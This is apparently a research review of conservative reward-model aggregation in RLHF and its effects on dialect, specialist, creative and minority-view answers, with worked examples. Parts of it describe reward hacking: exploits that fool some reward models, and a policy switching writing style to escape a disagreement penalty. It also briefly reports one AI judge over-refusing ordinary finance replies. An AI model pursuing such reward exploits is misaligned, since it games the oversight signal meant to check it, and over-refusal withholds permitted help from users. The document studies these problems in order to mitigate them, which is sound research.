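Suppose a developer picks five of the 17 models at random and all five give the standard reply the same score. The table gives a rough estimate of how far the standard reply would then outscore the dialect reply on average. The estimate treats the effect sizes as score gaps on a common scale, which they are not.

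| Replies | Lead under the mean | Lead under the minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated, after a dialect prompt | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Human-written, no prompt | −0.07 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

On translated text, using the minimum instead of the mean increases the existing dialect penalty by about a third. On human-written text, the dialect version scores slightly higher under the mean, but the standard version scores higher under the minimum. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ would add only 0.01 on translated text and 0.03 on human-written text, because it responds weakly to differences this small.

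These numbers are only illustrative. A large effect size can come from a tiny gap in almost every pair, so the model with the largest effect size may not deduct the most points. The 17 models also come from many developers. Five reward models trained by one developer on the same data would probably have more similar biases, and taking the minimum would then add less to the penalty.

The calculation also leaves out random variation, which could make the minimum more harmful. The expected deduction grows with the spread of the scores, so dialect replies would lose more if reward models scored them less consistently. Lower accuracy on dialect suggests this but doesn't establish it, because a reward model can also pick the wrong reply more often if it gives good and bad replies more similar scores. Mire and colleagues tested each model separately, as did Yang, so neither study shows whether several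 models' scores differ more for dialect replies.

A bias against dialect questions could also do harm when the reward is the minimum of several models' scores. If one model scores every reply to a prompt low, the minimum tends to follow that model's ranking. The replies dialect speakers get would then depend on one model's scores, while replies to other users might depend on several. The shifts Yang measured are small, so this would probably affect only prompts on which the models' scores were already close.

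### Other languages and dialects

Unfamiliar language doesn't always lower a reward model's score. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four language models prompted to grade replies, using professional translations of the same prompts and replies in 23 languages. The reward models gave higher scores to replies in languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and amount of text. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were near the top, and English came last.

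Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, which is the opposite of what conservative aggregation is meant to achieve. The language still predicted the score after the researchers accounted for uncertainty, so uncertainty explains only part of the effect.

A group of users can get high scores from a reward model and still get less accurate rankings. *M-RewardBench* (2024), which created the translated test, found that every reward model it compared did worse across the 23 languages than in English, by up to 13%.

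The shifts can be large. One reward model scored a poor reply to a question about free speech at −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. It still ranked the better reply first in both languages, so the shift would do no harm if developers used this model alone to rank replies. In an ensemble whose other members shifted less, the same model would often give the lowest score in English but rarely in Ukrainian. The minimum score would then come from different reward models in different languages.

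Reward models do seem to differ in this way. Zhou and colleagues calculated each evaluator's average score for every language, then correlated these averages between evaluators. The correlation was 0.59 for two reward models built on the same Llama model, but close to zero for some pairs of evaluators from different families. However, these averages don't show how widely the scores for a single reply spread.

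*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that spread. Six language models judged the same chatbot replies in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, giving yes-or-no answers on six criteria, such as whether the reply was safe and whether it was helpful. The judges often disagreed about the same reply, and this held across languages, topics and criteria.

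In their English results, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies about regulated subjects such as finance as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges didn't. If a developer used the lowest of the six verdicts as a reward, Haiku's verdict would determine the reward in most of these cases. But these were safety verdicts from prompted language models, and the study compared translations into other languages, not dialects.

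*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) examined whether each judge is consistent with itself across a wider range of dialects. Three language models rated the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties. For ten English dialects, the judges' accuracy differed from their accuracy on standard English by an average of only 2 to 4 points. But a judge can change its verdict on many statements and still have the same accuracy if it gains as many correct answers as it loses. A bigger problem was that, averaged over all the varieties, the judges matched human ratings only about half the time.

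Automated judges' agreement with people can also differ sharply between languages of the same region. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes an evaluation of Indian languages in which agreement was especially poor in Bengali.

### Systems that abstain when unsure

Researchers have studied a related form of caution in more detail, where a system abstains from answering when its confidence is too low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five but helped some groups much less than others.

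The MultiNLI dataset tests whether one sentence follows from another. Models often associate words such as "not" with contradiction, so they do badly on sentence pairs where that association is wrong. When the system answered only the half of the examples it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, abstaining lowered accuracy for the worst-served group.

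To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin. The margin equals the system's confidence if the prediction is right, and minus its confidence if the prediction is wrong. With a confidence threshold $\tau$, the system drops every prediction with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Its accuracy on the rest is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

where $F(m)$ is the share of predictions with a margin below $m$. The numerator counts the right answers that remain, and the denominator counts all the answers that remain.

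Suppose each group's margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is also 1. In a group with an average margin of 1, abstaining raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. In a group with an average margin of −0.4, it lowers accuracy from 34% to 23%, because most of the confident predictions for this group are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

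A group can gain accuracy when a system abstains and still fall further behind other groups. The researchers compared the real system with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. The real system was substantially less accurate for the worst-served group. When they trained models to have similar accuracy in every group from the start, abstaining helped all the groups.

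Confident mistakes are also a problem in ranking. When all the reward models in an ensemble make the same error, a penalty for disagreement can't detect it. If reward models share more of their errors on dialect text than on standard text, conservative aggregation will protect dialect speakers less from bad replies. The 4-point accuracy gap between the dialects makes this plausible, but nobody has measured how much of that gap comes from shared errors.

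A system that abstains when uncertain applies the same threshold to everyone, so a group with more uncertain cases gets fewer answers. Conservative reward aggregation can have a similar effect in systems that use a fixed cutoff, for instance to block replies with a low reward or to decline to answer when every draft scores badly. If reward models disagreed more about all replies to dialect prompts, a conservative rule would push more of those replies below the cutoff. This wouldn't happen in a system that only ranks replies to the same prompt, because extra uncertainty that affects all of them equally doesn't systematically change their order.

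Such a cutoff could also raise legal questions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines uncertainty thresholds under the UK's Equality Act, using hypothetical cases about loans and criminal sentencing. It argues that a threshold applied to everyone in the same way can still amount to indirect discrimination if a protected group crosses it more often and is disadvantaged as a result. The organization would then have to show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which is harder when less harmful options exist. The article considers showing an uncertain prediction with a warning easier to justify than withholding it. It contains no new experiment and doesn't discuss reward models. The Act lists race but not dialect as a protected characteristic, so a claim about dialect would probably depend on the link between the two.

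### Do ensembles narrow or widen gaps between groups?

*FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) found that averaging several image classifiers helped the worst-served groups most. In a test of recognizing hair color in photos, the training data contained very few blond men. Averaging 20 models raised overall accuracy from 92% to 94%, and accuracy for blond men from 9% to 22%. In other tests, overall accuracy leveled off after four or five models, while accuracy on the hardest categories kept improving up to 50.

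*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found that averaging models' predictions often favored the group that was already better off. In one test, ten models judged whether people in photos were over or under 40. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy by 2.2 points. But the true positive rate, the share of positive cases correctly identified, rose for men and stayed the same for women, which widened the gap between them by 1.7 points. Women still benefited from fewer false positives.

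Despite their opposite results, the two groups give the same explanation. Averaging helps most where the models disagree, because different mistakes can cancel out. In Ko and colleagues' tests, the models disagreed more about the worst-served groups. In many of Schweighofer and colleagues' tests, they disagreed more about cases from the advantaged group. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested the explanation by building an artificial dataset in which they could control disagreement. A group's advantage from averaging grew as disagreement about that group increased.

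If the same holds for reward models, and they disagree a lot about dialect replies, averaging their scores would especially help dialect speakers. Taking the minimum would especially hurt them, since disagreement lowers the minimum score. If reward models mostly agree in penalizing dialect, neither rule would help much. These experiments used image labels and didn't test the minimum, so they support the reasoning but provide little evidence about the size of the effect.

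### Do dialect speakers want replies in dialect?

Marking down dialect replies harms dialect speakers only if they want such replies. To test whether they do, Finch and colleagues had three language models rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium or strong African American English. Twelve students who had grown up around the dialect and used it often rated the results for qualities such as warmth, trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role.

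The standard English chatbot scored best on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability. The chatbot that used strong dialect scored worst. On this evidence, a reward model that scores standard English replies higher may be matching what many dialect speakers want, and a conservative rule that widens the gap would do them little harm.

The result may partly reflect poor imitation. The language models relied heavily on altered spellings, particularly in the strong version, and Finch and colleagues think this may have come across as exaggerated and offensive. The models were supposed to write as a middle-aged woman, but raters commented that most of them sounded like a young man. The students were also judging replies to someone else's messages, and the researchers had rewritten only the chatbot's side of each conversation in the dialect.

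Preferences also depended on the setting. Eight students who rated spoken chatbots preferred an African American voice to a standard American one. The voice worked best with standard wording, but with a little dialect the chatbot still seemed warmer and more like the listener than the standard version. Twenty or fewer students from one university can't represent all speakers of the dialect. A person who explicitly asks for dialect, perhaps for a character in a story, is also worse off if the system marks down good attempts at it.

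Users get less helpful replies when a reward model ranks a worse reply higher, whichever dialect they prefer in a reply. The 4-point drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found harms users in this way under any aggregation rule. But they translated both the prompts and the replies into dialect, so their result doesn't show how accurately reward models rank standard replies to a dialect question.

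The dialect of the question also seems to matter. In Yang's tests, language models' accuracy on reasoning problems fell by about 3 points when the problems were in African American English, compared with at most 1.2 points when they were misspelled or translated. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) also found lower average accuracy on dialect questions, with steeper drops among questions the models had answered correctly in standard English. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy on these questions fell by 7 to 20 points in African American or Singaporean English. Part of that drop is probably chance, since some of the original correct answers on a multiple-choice test will have been lucky guesses. These studies tested the models that write answers, not the reward models that score them. But if the policy drafts fewer correct answers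 to a dialect question, the reward models have fewer good answers to choose from. Ranking mistakes then do more harm, because a rule that passes over one good answer is less likely to find another.

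## Do specialist, creative and minority-view answers lose out as well?

Conservative aggregation probably passes over some good specialist and creative answers, but no study appears to have compared aggregation rules on either. Reward models do little better than chance at judging creative writing when grammar, facts and length don't reveal the better text. In medicine and law, AI judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but only in tests that give the judges detailed checklists. On contested questions, a conservative rule may favor bland answers, which could leave people with minority views better or worse off.

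### Experts and AI judges

Experts often disagree about specialist answers. In HealthBench, a large test of medical AI, physicians decide whether a chatbot's answer meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between a physician and an AI judge.

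Other fields show a similar pattern. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two experts was 0.59, and agreement between three AI judges and the experts ranged from 0.54 to 0.61. In *LexRubric* (2026), an AI judge's agreement with three legal experts averaged 0.59. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety, where physicians also agreed poorly with each other.

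The AI judges in these results were probably better informed than most reward models, because they had checklists written for the task and reward models usually don't. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a judge's grades had a correlation of 0.63 with experts' grades when it had a checklist and only 0.20 when it didn't. The human graders had a correlation of 0.99 with each other, so the judge's errors came from a lack of knowledge, not from real disagreement about quality. Even a reward model built to check medical reasoning was right only 57% and 60% of the time in two categories of *MedPRMBench* (2026). In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid the problem by checking the final answer or running the program.

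Reward models may also favor the better-known answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias", in which AI judges prefer text about commonly known facts to a response that follows the instruction precisely.

Physicians don't seem to disagree much more about specialist topics. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 300 pairs of medical specialties and found no significant difference in disagreement between any two. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. If reward models disagree more than physicians do about specialist answers, a likely cause is that the models lack specialist knowledge.

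Physicians also split far more often over poorly rated answers (38.5% of cases) than over those that nearly everyone passed (1.9%). Part of this gap is automatic, because an answer that everyone passes can't cause a split, but a weaker pattern remained when the researchers left the case being examined out of the quality rating. If reward models disagreed in the same pattern as physicians, a penalty for disagreement would mostly affect mediocre answers. But a reward model that lacks the relevant knowledge might give an excellent answer a low score.

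Standard tests may miss this problem. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used one language model to label factual answers as accurate or inaccurate and a second to check the labels. It discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed. Correct but little-known answers may be especially common among the discarded items.

### When only some reward models know the answer

Suppose someone describes symptoms that usually indicate a common illness but here point to a rare one. The correct answer names the rare illness, and a familiar but wrong answer names the common one. Reward models that recognize the rare illness give the correct answer 3 and the familiar answer 0.5. The others give the correct answer 0 and the familiar answer 2. The table lists the correct answer's reward first, then the familiar answer's.

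| Models that recognize the correct answer | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.6, 1.7 | 0, 2 | 0, 0.5 |
| 2 of 5 | 1.2, 1.4 | 0, 2 | 0, 0.5 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.8, 1.1 | 3, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.4, 0.8 | 3, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 5 of 5 | 3, 0.5 | 3, 0.5 | 3, 0.5 |

When only one model recognizes the correct answer, the mean, median and minimum all choose the wrong one, so the loss isn't specific to conservative aggregation. The mean would choose correctly only if that model scored the correct answer above 8.5. Once three or four models recognize the answer, the mean and median choose it but the minimum still doesn't, so in those cases the minimum causes the loss.

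The minimum rule does much better if informed models firmly reject the familiar answer. If they score it at −1, its minimum falls below the correct answer's minimum of 0. The minimum rule then selects the correct answer even when only one model is informed, while the mean still favors the familiar answer, 1.4 to 0.6. Under the minimum rule, a single informed model can block a wrong answer but can't promote a correct one. It is unknown which happens more often in practice.

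Taking the highest score would rescue the correct answer here, but it would also let through exploits that fool only one model.

### Creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and they kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. Four reward models of the usual kind, which output only a number, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error, but leaving out one of those two sets of results raises the average only to 53.5%.

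Most annotators agreed on these pairs, so ignorance explains the errors better than differences in taste do. A reward model that wrote out its reasoning before deciding did better, reaching 81.8% in English, but two others of that kind reached only 56.8% and 62.5%.

The results also show that reward models disagree about creative writing. On English poetry, one general-purpose reward model was right 72% of the time and another 56%, so they must have disagreed on at least 16% of the pairs. *Beyond Correctness* cites 95% accuracy on an older test with objective answers, and two models that accurate can disagree on at most 10% of pairs. The poetry figures probably come from only about 25 pairs, so they are imprecise.

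Some other tests depend more on taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found that seven reward models scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on subjective everyday tasks, although their scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. The paper attributes this apparent ceiling to disagreement between people, whose preferences it estimates split about 70 to 30 on such tasks. In *LitBench* (2025), leading AI judges matched readers' preferences for stories roughly 70% of the time, and small open models did so 56–60% of the time.

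These tests record which text a reward model prefers. A penalty for disagreement would be harmful if several models' scores varied more for an original text than for an ordinary one, but the tests don't measure that variation, so it remains an inference.

### The preference for familiar text

Preference data tend to favor familiar text, whatever the aggregation rule. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct, then measured how probable each response was under a language model with no preference training. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. When a response's probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

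In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one under a language model 51.6% to 61.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. Some of those preferences came from AI judges. Part of the effect may also reflect real differences in quality, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and the clearer one may be more probable.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues show how a small bias of this kind can narrow what a policy writes. Suppose a reward model adds $\alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ to an answer's true quality $q$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. After training with a KL coefficient of $\beta$, the best policy is

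$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative shares. Take three equally good jokes that the starting policy tells 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent is 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. These values are only illustrative, because the researchers measured the bias using the average log-probability per word fragment, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

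Conservative aggregation adds nothing to the typicality bias if every reward model has the same bias, but taking the minimum score can make it worse if the strength of the bias varies. Suppose five models have $\alpha$ values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Because log-probabilities are never positive, the model with the strongest bias gives every joke the lowest score of the five. Taking the minimum therefore raises the exponent from 3 to 3.8 and changes the shares to 85%, 12% and 3%. Most of the narrowing in this example comes from the ordinary bias, and the conservative rule adds a little more.

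Even that addition depends on each model's zero point. Suppose developers shift the scores so that all five models give the same score to a joke of average familiarity. The minimum score then comes from the least biased model for more familiar jokes and from the most biased model for less familiar ones. The score gap between two jokes equally far above and below average familiarity is the same as when the scores are averaged.

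### How much variety disappears

Several papers link preference training to less varied output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which training on example answers preserved variety but direct preference optimization reduced it. After that optimization, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test drew answers that all meant roughly the same thing. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) also cites experiments that trace the loss of variety to reinforcement learning from human feedback. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and dataset, models' output can be more varied than the human text it is meant to match.

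The size of the problem is disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers to the same prompt resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some effect remains.

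Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Less common comparisons came mostly from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 by asking for several answers with their probabilities. Preference training therefore seems to make unusual answers rarer without removing the model's ability to write them.

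None of these experiments varied the aggregation rule, so they can't show how much of the narrowing a conservative rule would add.

### Why some caution about unusual answers is justified

Unusual text is often bad. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that sampling less probable words adds more incoherence than novelty, and that quality is lower for both very probable and very improbable text.

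Training on creative writing also produces exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists several from one such run. By step 10, characters were exchanging lines that sounded profound but contradicted each other, which a reader might briefly mistake for originality. By step 15, stories contained garbled fragments and stray foreign-language characters, and by step 25 some ran well past 2,000 words with unnecessary epilogues.

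Reward models seem likely to give garbled text widely different scores, so a penalty for disagreement might lower its overall score. The penalty might not do the same for padded answers, because many reward models score longer answers higher.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead argues that varied answers are the rational choice when a prompt doesn't make clear what the user wants. This makes sense when people's tastes differ, but it offers less protection against answers that score high by exploiting the reward model.

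### Preference collapse

Optimization can almost eliminate a minority's preferred answer even when the reward model is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. In their example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A policy that only maximizes the reward gives the first answer every time.

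A KL penalty weakens the effect. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first answer, a perfect reward model scores it $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ higher. Training then multiplies the starting odds of that answer by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the majority's answer if it gave each answer half the time before training.

| People who prefer the answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
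|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 54% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The result also depends on how often the starting policy already gives the majority's answer. If it does so 80% of the time and 70% of people prefer that answer, training with $\beta = 1$ raises the answer's share to 90%.

Xiao and colleagues looked for this imbalance in two language models. For random pairs of answers, the starting policy often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They note that differences in length may explain this, since longer answers have much lower probabilities. So the experiment shows that a starting policy can be very lopsided, but not that training removed minority opinions.

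Conservative aggregation doesn't prevent preference collapse if every reward model has learned the majority's preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same responses. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, and over 75% of these disagreements involved factors such as the level of detail or an ambiguous request. Reward models still scored one response above the other by about as much as they did when people agreed. Even when most annotators called a pair a tie, one leading reward model gave the higher-scoring response a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% when people clearly agreed.

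The researchers tested each reward model separately, so they didn't measure disagreement within an ensemble.

Reward models also seem less accurate when people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and reward models' scores correlated less with the average rating for the answers people disagreed about most. Some of that drop may be statistical, because correlations tend to fall when the answers' average ratings are close together.

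### Bland answers to contested questions

Ordinary preference training can already favor a bland answer. Its ranking by Borda count tends to put broadly acceptable answers above polarizing ones, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Suppose a chatbot can take one side of a political question, take the other side, or avoid the question:

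- 51% of people prefer the first side, then the evasive answer, then the second side.
- 40% prefer the second side, then the evasive answer, then the first side.
- 9% prefer the evasive answer, then the second side, then the first side.

A 51% majority prefers the first side to either alternative, so its average win rate is 51%. The evasive answer wins 49% of comparisons with the first side and 60% with the second, an average of 54.5%. It therefore ranks first on average win rate before anyone applies a conservative rule.

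A conservative rule can add to this effect if the reward models represent different groups. Suppose three models learned from people on the first side and two from people on the second. Each model scores its own side's answer at 2, the other side's at −1 and an evasive answer at 0.3.

| Answer | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First side | 0.8 | 2 | −1 |
| Second side | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
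| Evasive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The mean and median choose the majority's answer, while the minimum chooses the evasive one. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ also chooses the evasive answer, because it lowers the reward for the majority's answer to −0.28. The minimum would choose the evasive answer even if both groups scored it at −0.9.

In this example the majority loses out under the minimum, because its members get an answer worth 0.3 to them instead of 2. People in the minority don't get the answer they want under any of these rules, but the evasive answer, worth 0.3 to them, is better than the majority's preferred answer, worth −1. Some people may also want a chatbot to avoid taking sides.

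No experiment appears to have tested whether conservative aggregation makes answers to contested questions blander. AI judges may even make them less bland. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that judges consistently picked a winner where people disagreed, and marked systems down for refusing an unsafe request or asking the user to clarify an ambiguous one. If reward models also score evasive answers low, and lower than answers taking the opposing side, then using the minimum score across models would no longer favor evasive answers.

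## How can the penalty be aimed at exploits and not at all disagreement?

The best-supported way to handle a disputed answer is to gather more evidence about it instead of lowering its score. In several experiments, sending about a quarter of cases or fewer to a stronger judge brought most of the benefit of sending them all, although harder tests needed more. Remedies that take fewer resources, such as milder rules or an allowance for normal disagreement, protect good answers but make some exploits easier. The experiments measure average quality, so any benefit to dialect speakers or specialists is an inference.

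These remedies all assume that reward models disagree because some of them are wrong, and not because people want different things.

### Milder rules

Replacing the minimum with a less strict formula requires no extra resources. The options include the median, the second-lowest score, a variance penalty with a lower $\lambda$, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.

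Suppose a standard answer scores 1.0 with all five reward models. A better answer in dialect scores 1.7 with each model that scores it correctly and −0.3 with each that underrates it. An exploit scores 7 with each model it works on and 0 with the others. The table shows how many models must be wrong before each rule picks the wrong answer, so higher numbers are better in both columns.

| Rule | Models fooled before the exploit beats the standard answer | Models misreading before the dialect answer loses to it |
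|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 3 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Second-lowest score | 4 | 2 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 4 | 1 |
| Minimum | 5 | 1 |

In this example, the median is at least as good as the mean, the trimmed mean and the weaker variance penalty on both counts. The second-lowest score is at least as good as the stronger variance penalty. That leaves the median, the second-lowest score and the minimum. A rule that takes the $j$-th lowest of $k$ scores fails against an exploit once $k-j+1$ models overrate it, and rejects a good answer once $j$ models underrate it. These two numbers add up to $k+1$, so changing $j$ can't improve both.

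The median fails when a majority of the models share an error. If three of five models overrate the exploit, its median score is 7. This can happen in practice, since three of the five reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble led to the surge in lists.

A smaller variance penalty also leaves more room for exploits. If a share $p$ of the models give an exploit the score $z$ and the rest give it 0, its reward is

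$$pz - \lambda p(1-p)z^2 \;\le\; \frac{p}{4\lambda(1-p)}$$

Halving $\lambda$ therefore doubles the highest score an exploit can get. If an exploit fools two of the five models, that maximum is 0.33 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.67 at $\lambda = 0.1$. A score of 1.67 is enough to beat the standard answer.

The median's win rate fell between those of the mean and the minimum in five of Eisenstein and colleagues' six best-of-n comparisons. But when Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels and drew thousands of answers, averaging led to overoptimization and the stricter rules didn't. Milder rules therefore seem safest when reward models are accurate and optimization is light.

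### Charging only for unusual disagreement

A relative penalty applies only to disagreement beyond what is normal for acceptable answers. If $\bar r$ is the mean score, $s$ the standard deviation of the scores and $s_0$ the normal standard deviation, the reward is

$$R = \bar r - \lambda \max(0,\; s - s_0)$$

Suppose a dialect answer has a mean of 1.3 and a spread of 0.8, where 0.7 is normal for dialect. With $\lambda = 1$, the relative penalty is 0.1 and the reward is 1.2. A standard English answer with a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.3, which is normal for standard English, keeps its reward of 1.0, so the dialect answer ranks higher. If the penalty covered the whole spread, the dialect answer would get 0.5 and the standard answer 0.7, and the order would reverse.

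The baseline for normal spread can come from other answers to the same prompt or from the same kind of text. Subtracting a same-prompt baseline changes the ranking only because the penalty can't go below zero. Without that floor, the penalty would fall by the same amount for every answer to the prompt. With either baseline, people have to decide which answers are acceptable, because if exploits are included, their spread counts as normal and they aren't penalized.

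The spread is also hard to measure. With five models, the measured spread of a single answer is typically off by about a third, so an answer whose true spread is 0.7 will often measure between 0.45 and 0.95. An excess of 0.1 is well within that noise. Even normal dialect answers would lose about 0.1 points on average, compared with 0.04 for normal standard ones. A higher threshold would fix this, but it would also allow exploits more spread before the penalty applies.

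A policy could also avoid the penalty by switching to the favored style. Suppose a bad answer has a mean score of 1.25 and a spread of 0.7. In standard English, the penalty is 0.4, so the answer's final score is 0.85 and it loses. If the policy rewrites it in dialect and the scores stay the same, there is no penalty, and its final score of 1.25 beats that of the good dialect answer. Switching style can raise the final score by at most $\lambda$ times the difference between the two styles' normal spreads, which is 0.4 here.

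Developers could prevent this by basing the allowance on the user's dialect instead of the answer's, since the policy doesn't write the prompt. But then dialect speakers would get weaker protection, because any exploit with a spread below 0.7 would escape the penalty on their prompts. The system would also have to infer each user's dialect, which is sensitive information because dialect is linked to race. People also mix dialects. If the system mistook the dialect speaker in the example for a standard speaker, the good answer would receive a penalty of 0.5, score 0.8 and lose.

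A developer might avoid some of these problems by translating each disputed answer into standard English and scoring it again. If the disagreement disappears, the wording probably caused it, and if it remains, the content is more likely the cause. This doubles the scoring work for those answers and depends on the translation keeping the meaning.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) is a partial precedent. Its reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The method calculates each new response's uncertainty relative to the policy's most recent responses, so it doesn't provide a separate baseline for dialect or specialist text.

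### Withholding a verdict

Another option is to learn nothing from a disputed answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with two AI judges. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the judges rated each answer against a checklist. If the two ratings differed by more than a set share of the scale, such as 30%, the researchers replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers to the same question. The training method reinforces answers that score above the average for their question and suppresses those below it, so a disputed answer had no direct effect on the model.

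Training on the average of the two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307 on HealthBench, the test of medical answers, which was worse than the 0.338 from the better judge alone. Withholding the most disputed answers, about 5% of the total, raised the score to 0.347.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. On a 1,000-question subset, the score was 0.314 with nothing withheld, 0.273 with 2% withheld, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. The low score at 2% is hard to explain except by chance differences between training runs. On science questions, the best setting withheld about 24% of answers, but its advantage over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant.

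Withholding a verdict on a disputed answer treats it as average, so a better-than-average one still scores lower than undisputed good answers. Liu and colleagues also warn that the filter may discard cases where one judge correctly spots a safety problem that the other misses.

Uncertainty can also indicate when two scores are too close to rank. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that popular reward models give very different scores to equally correct answers. When scoring answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who didn't win, scored −18.8.

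One remedy is to score each response several times with random parts of the reward model switched off. The variation between runs shows how precise the score is, and responses with scores too close to distinguish get the same reward. In a test on instruction following and mathematics, training on these grouped rewards was never significantly worse than training on the original scores, and often much better.

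If this method tied the dialect answer with the standard one, training would leave their relative odds unchanged. In the earlier example, taking the minimum cut the dialect answer's odds to about a third. But a tie wouldn't promote the better answer, and grouping can't correct a large error. At best, it would tie Farah with Sock, and both would still be far behind Djokovic.

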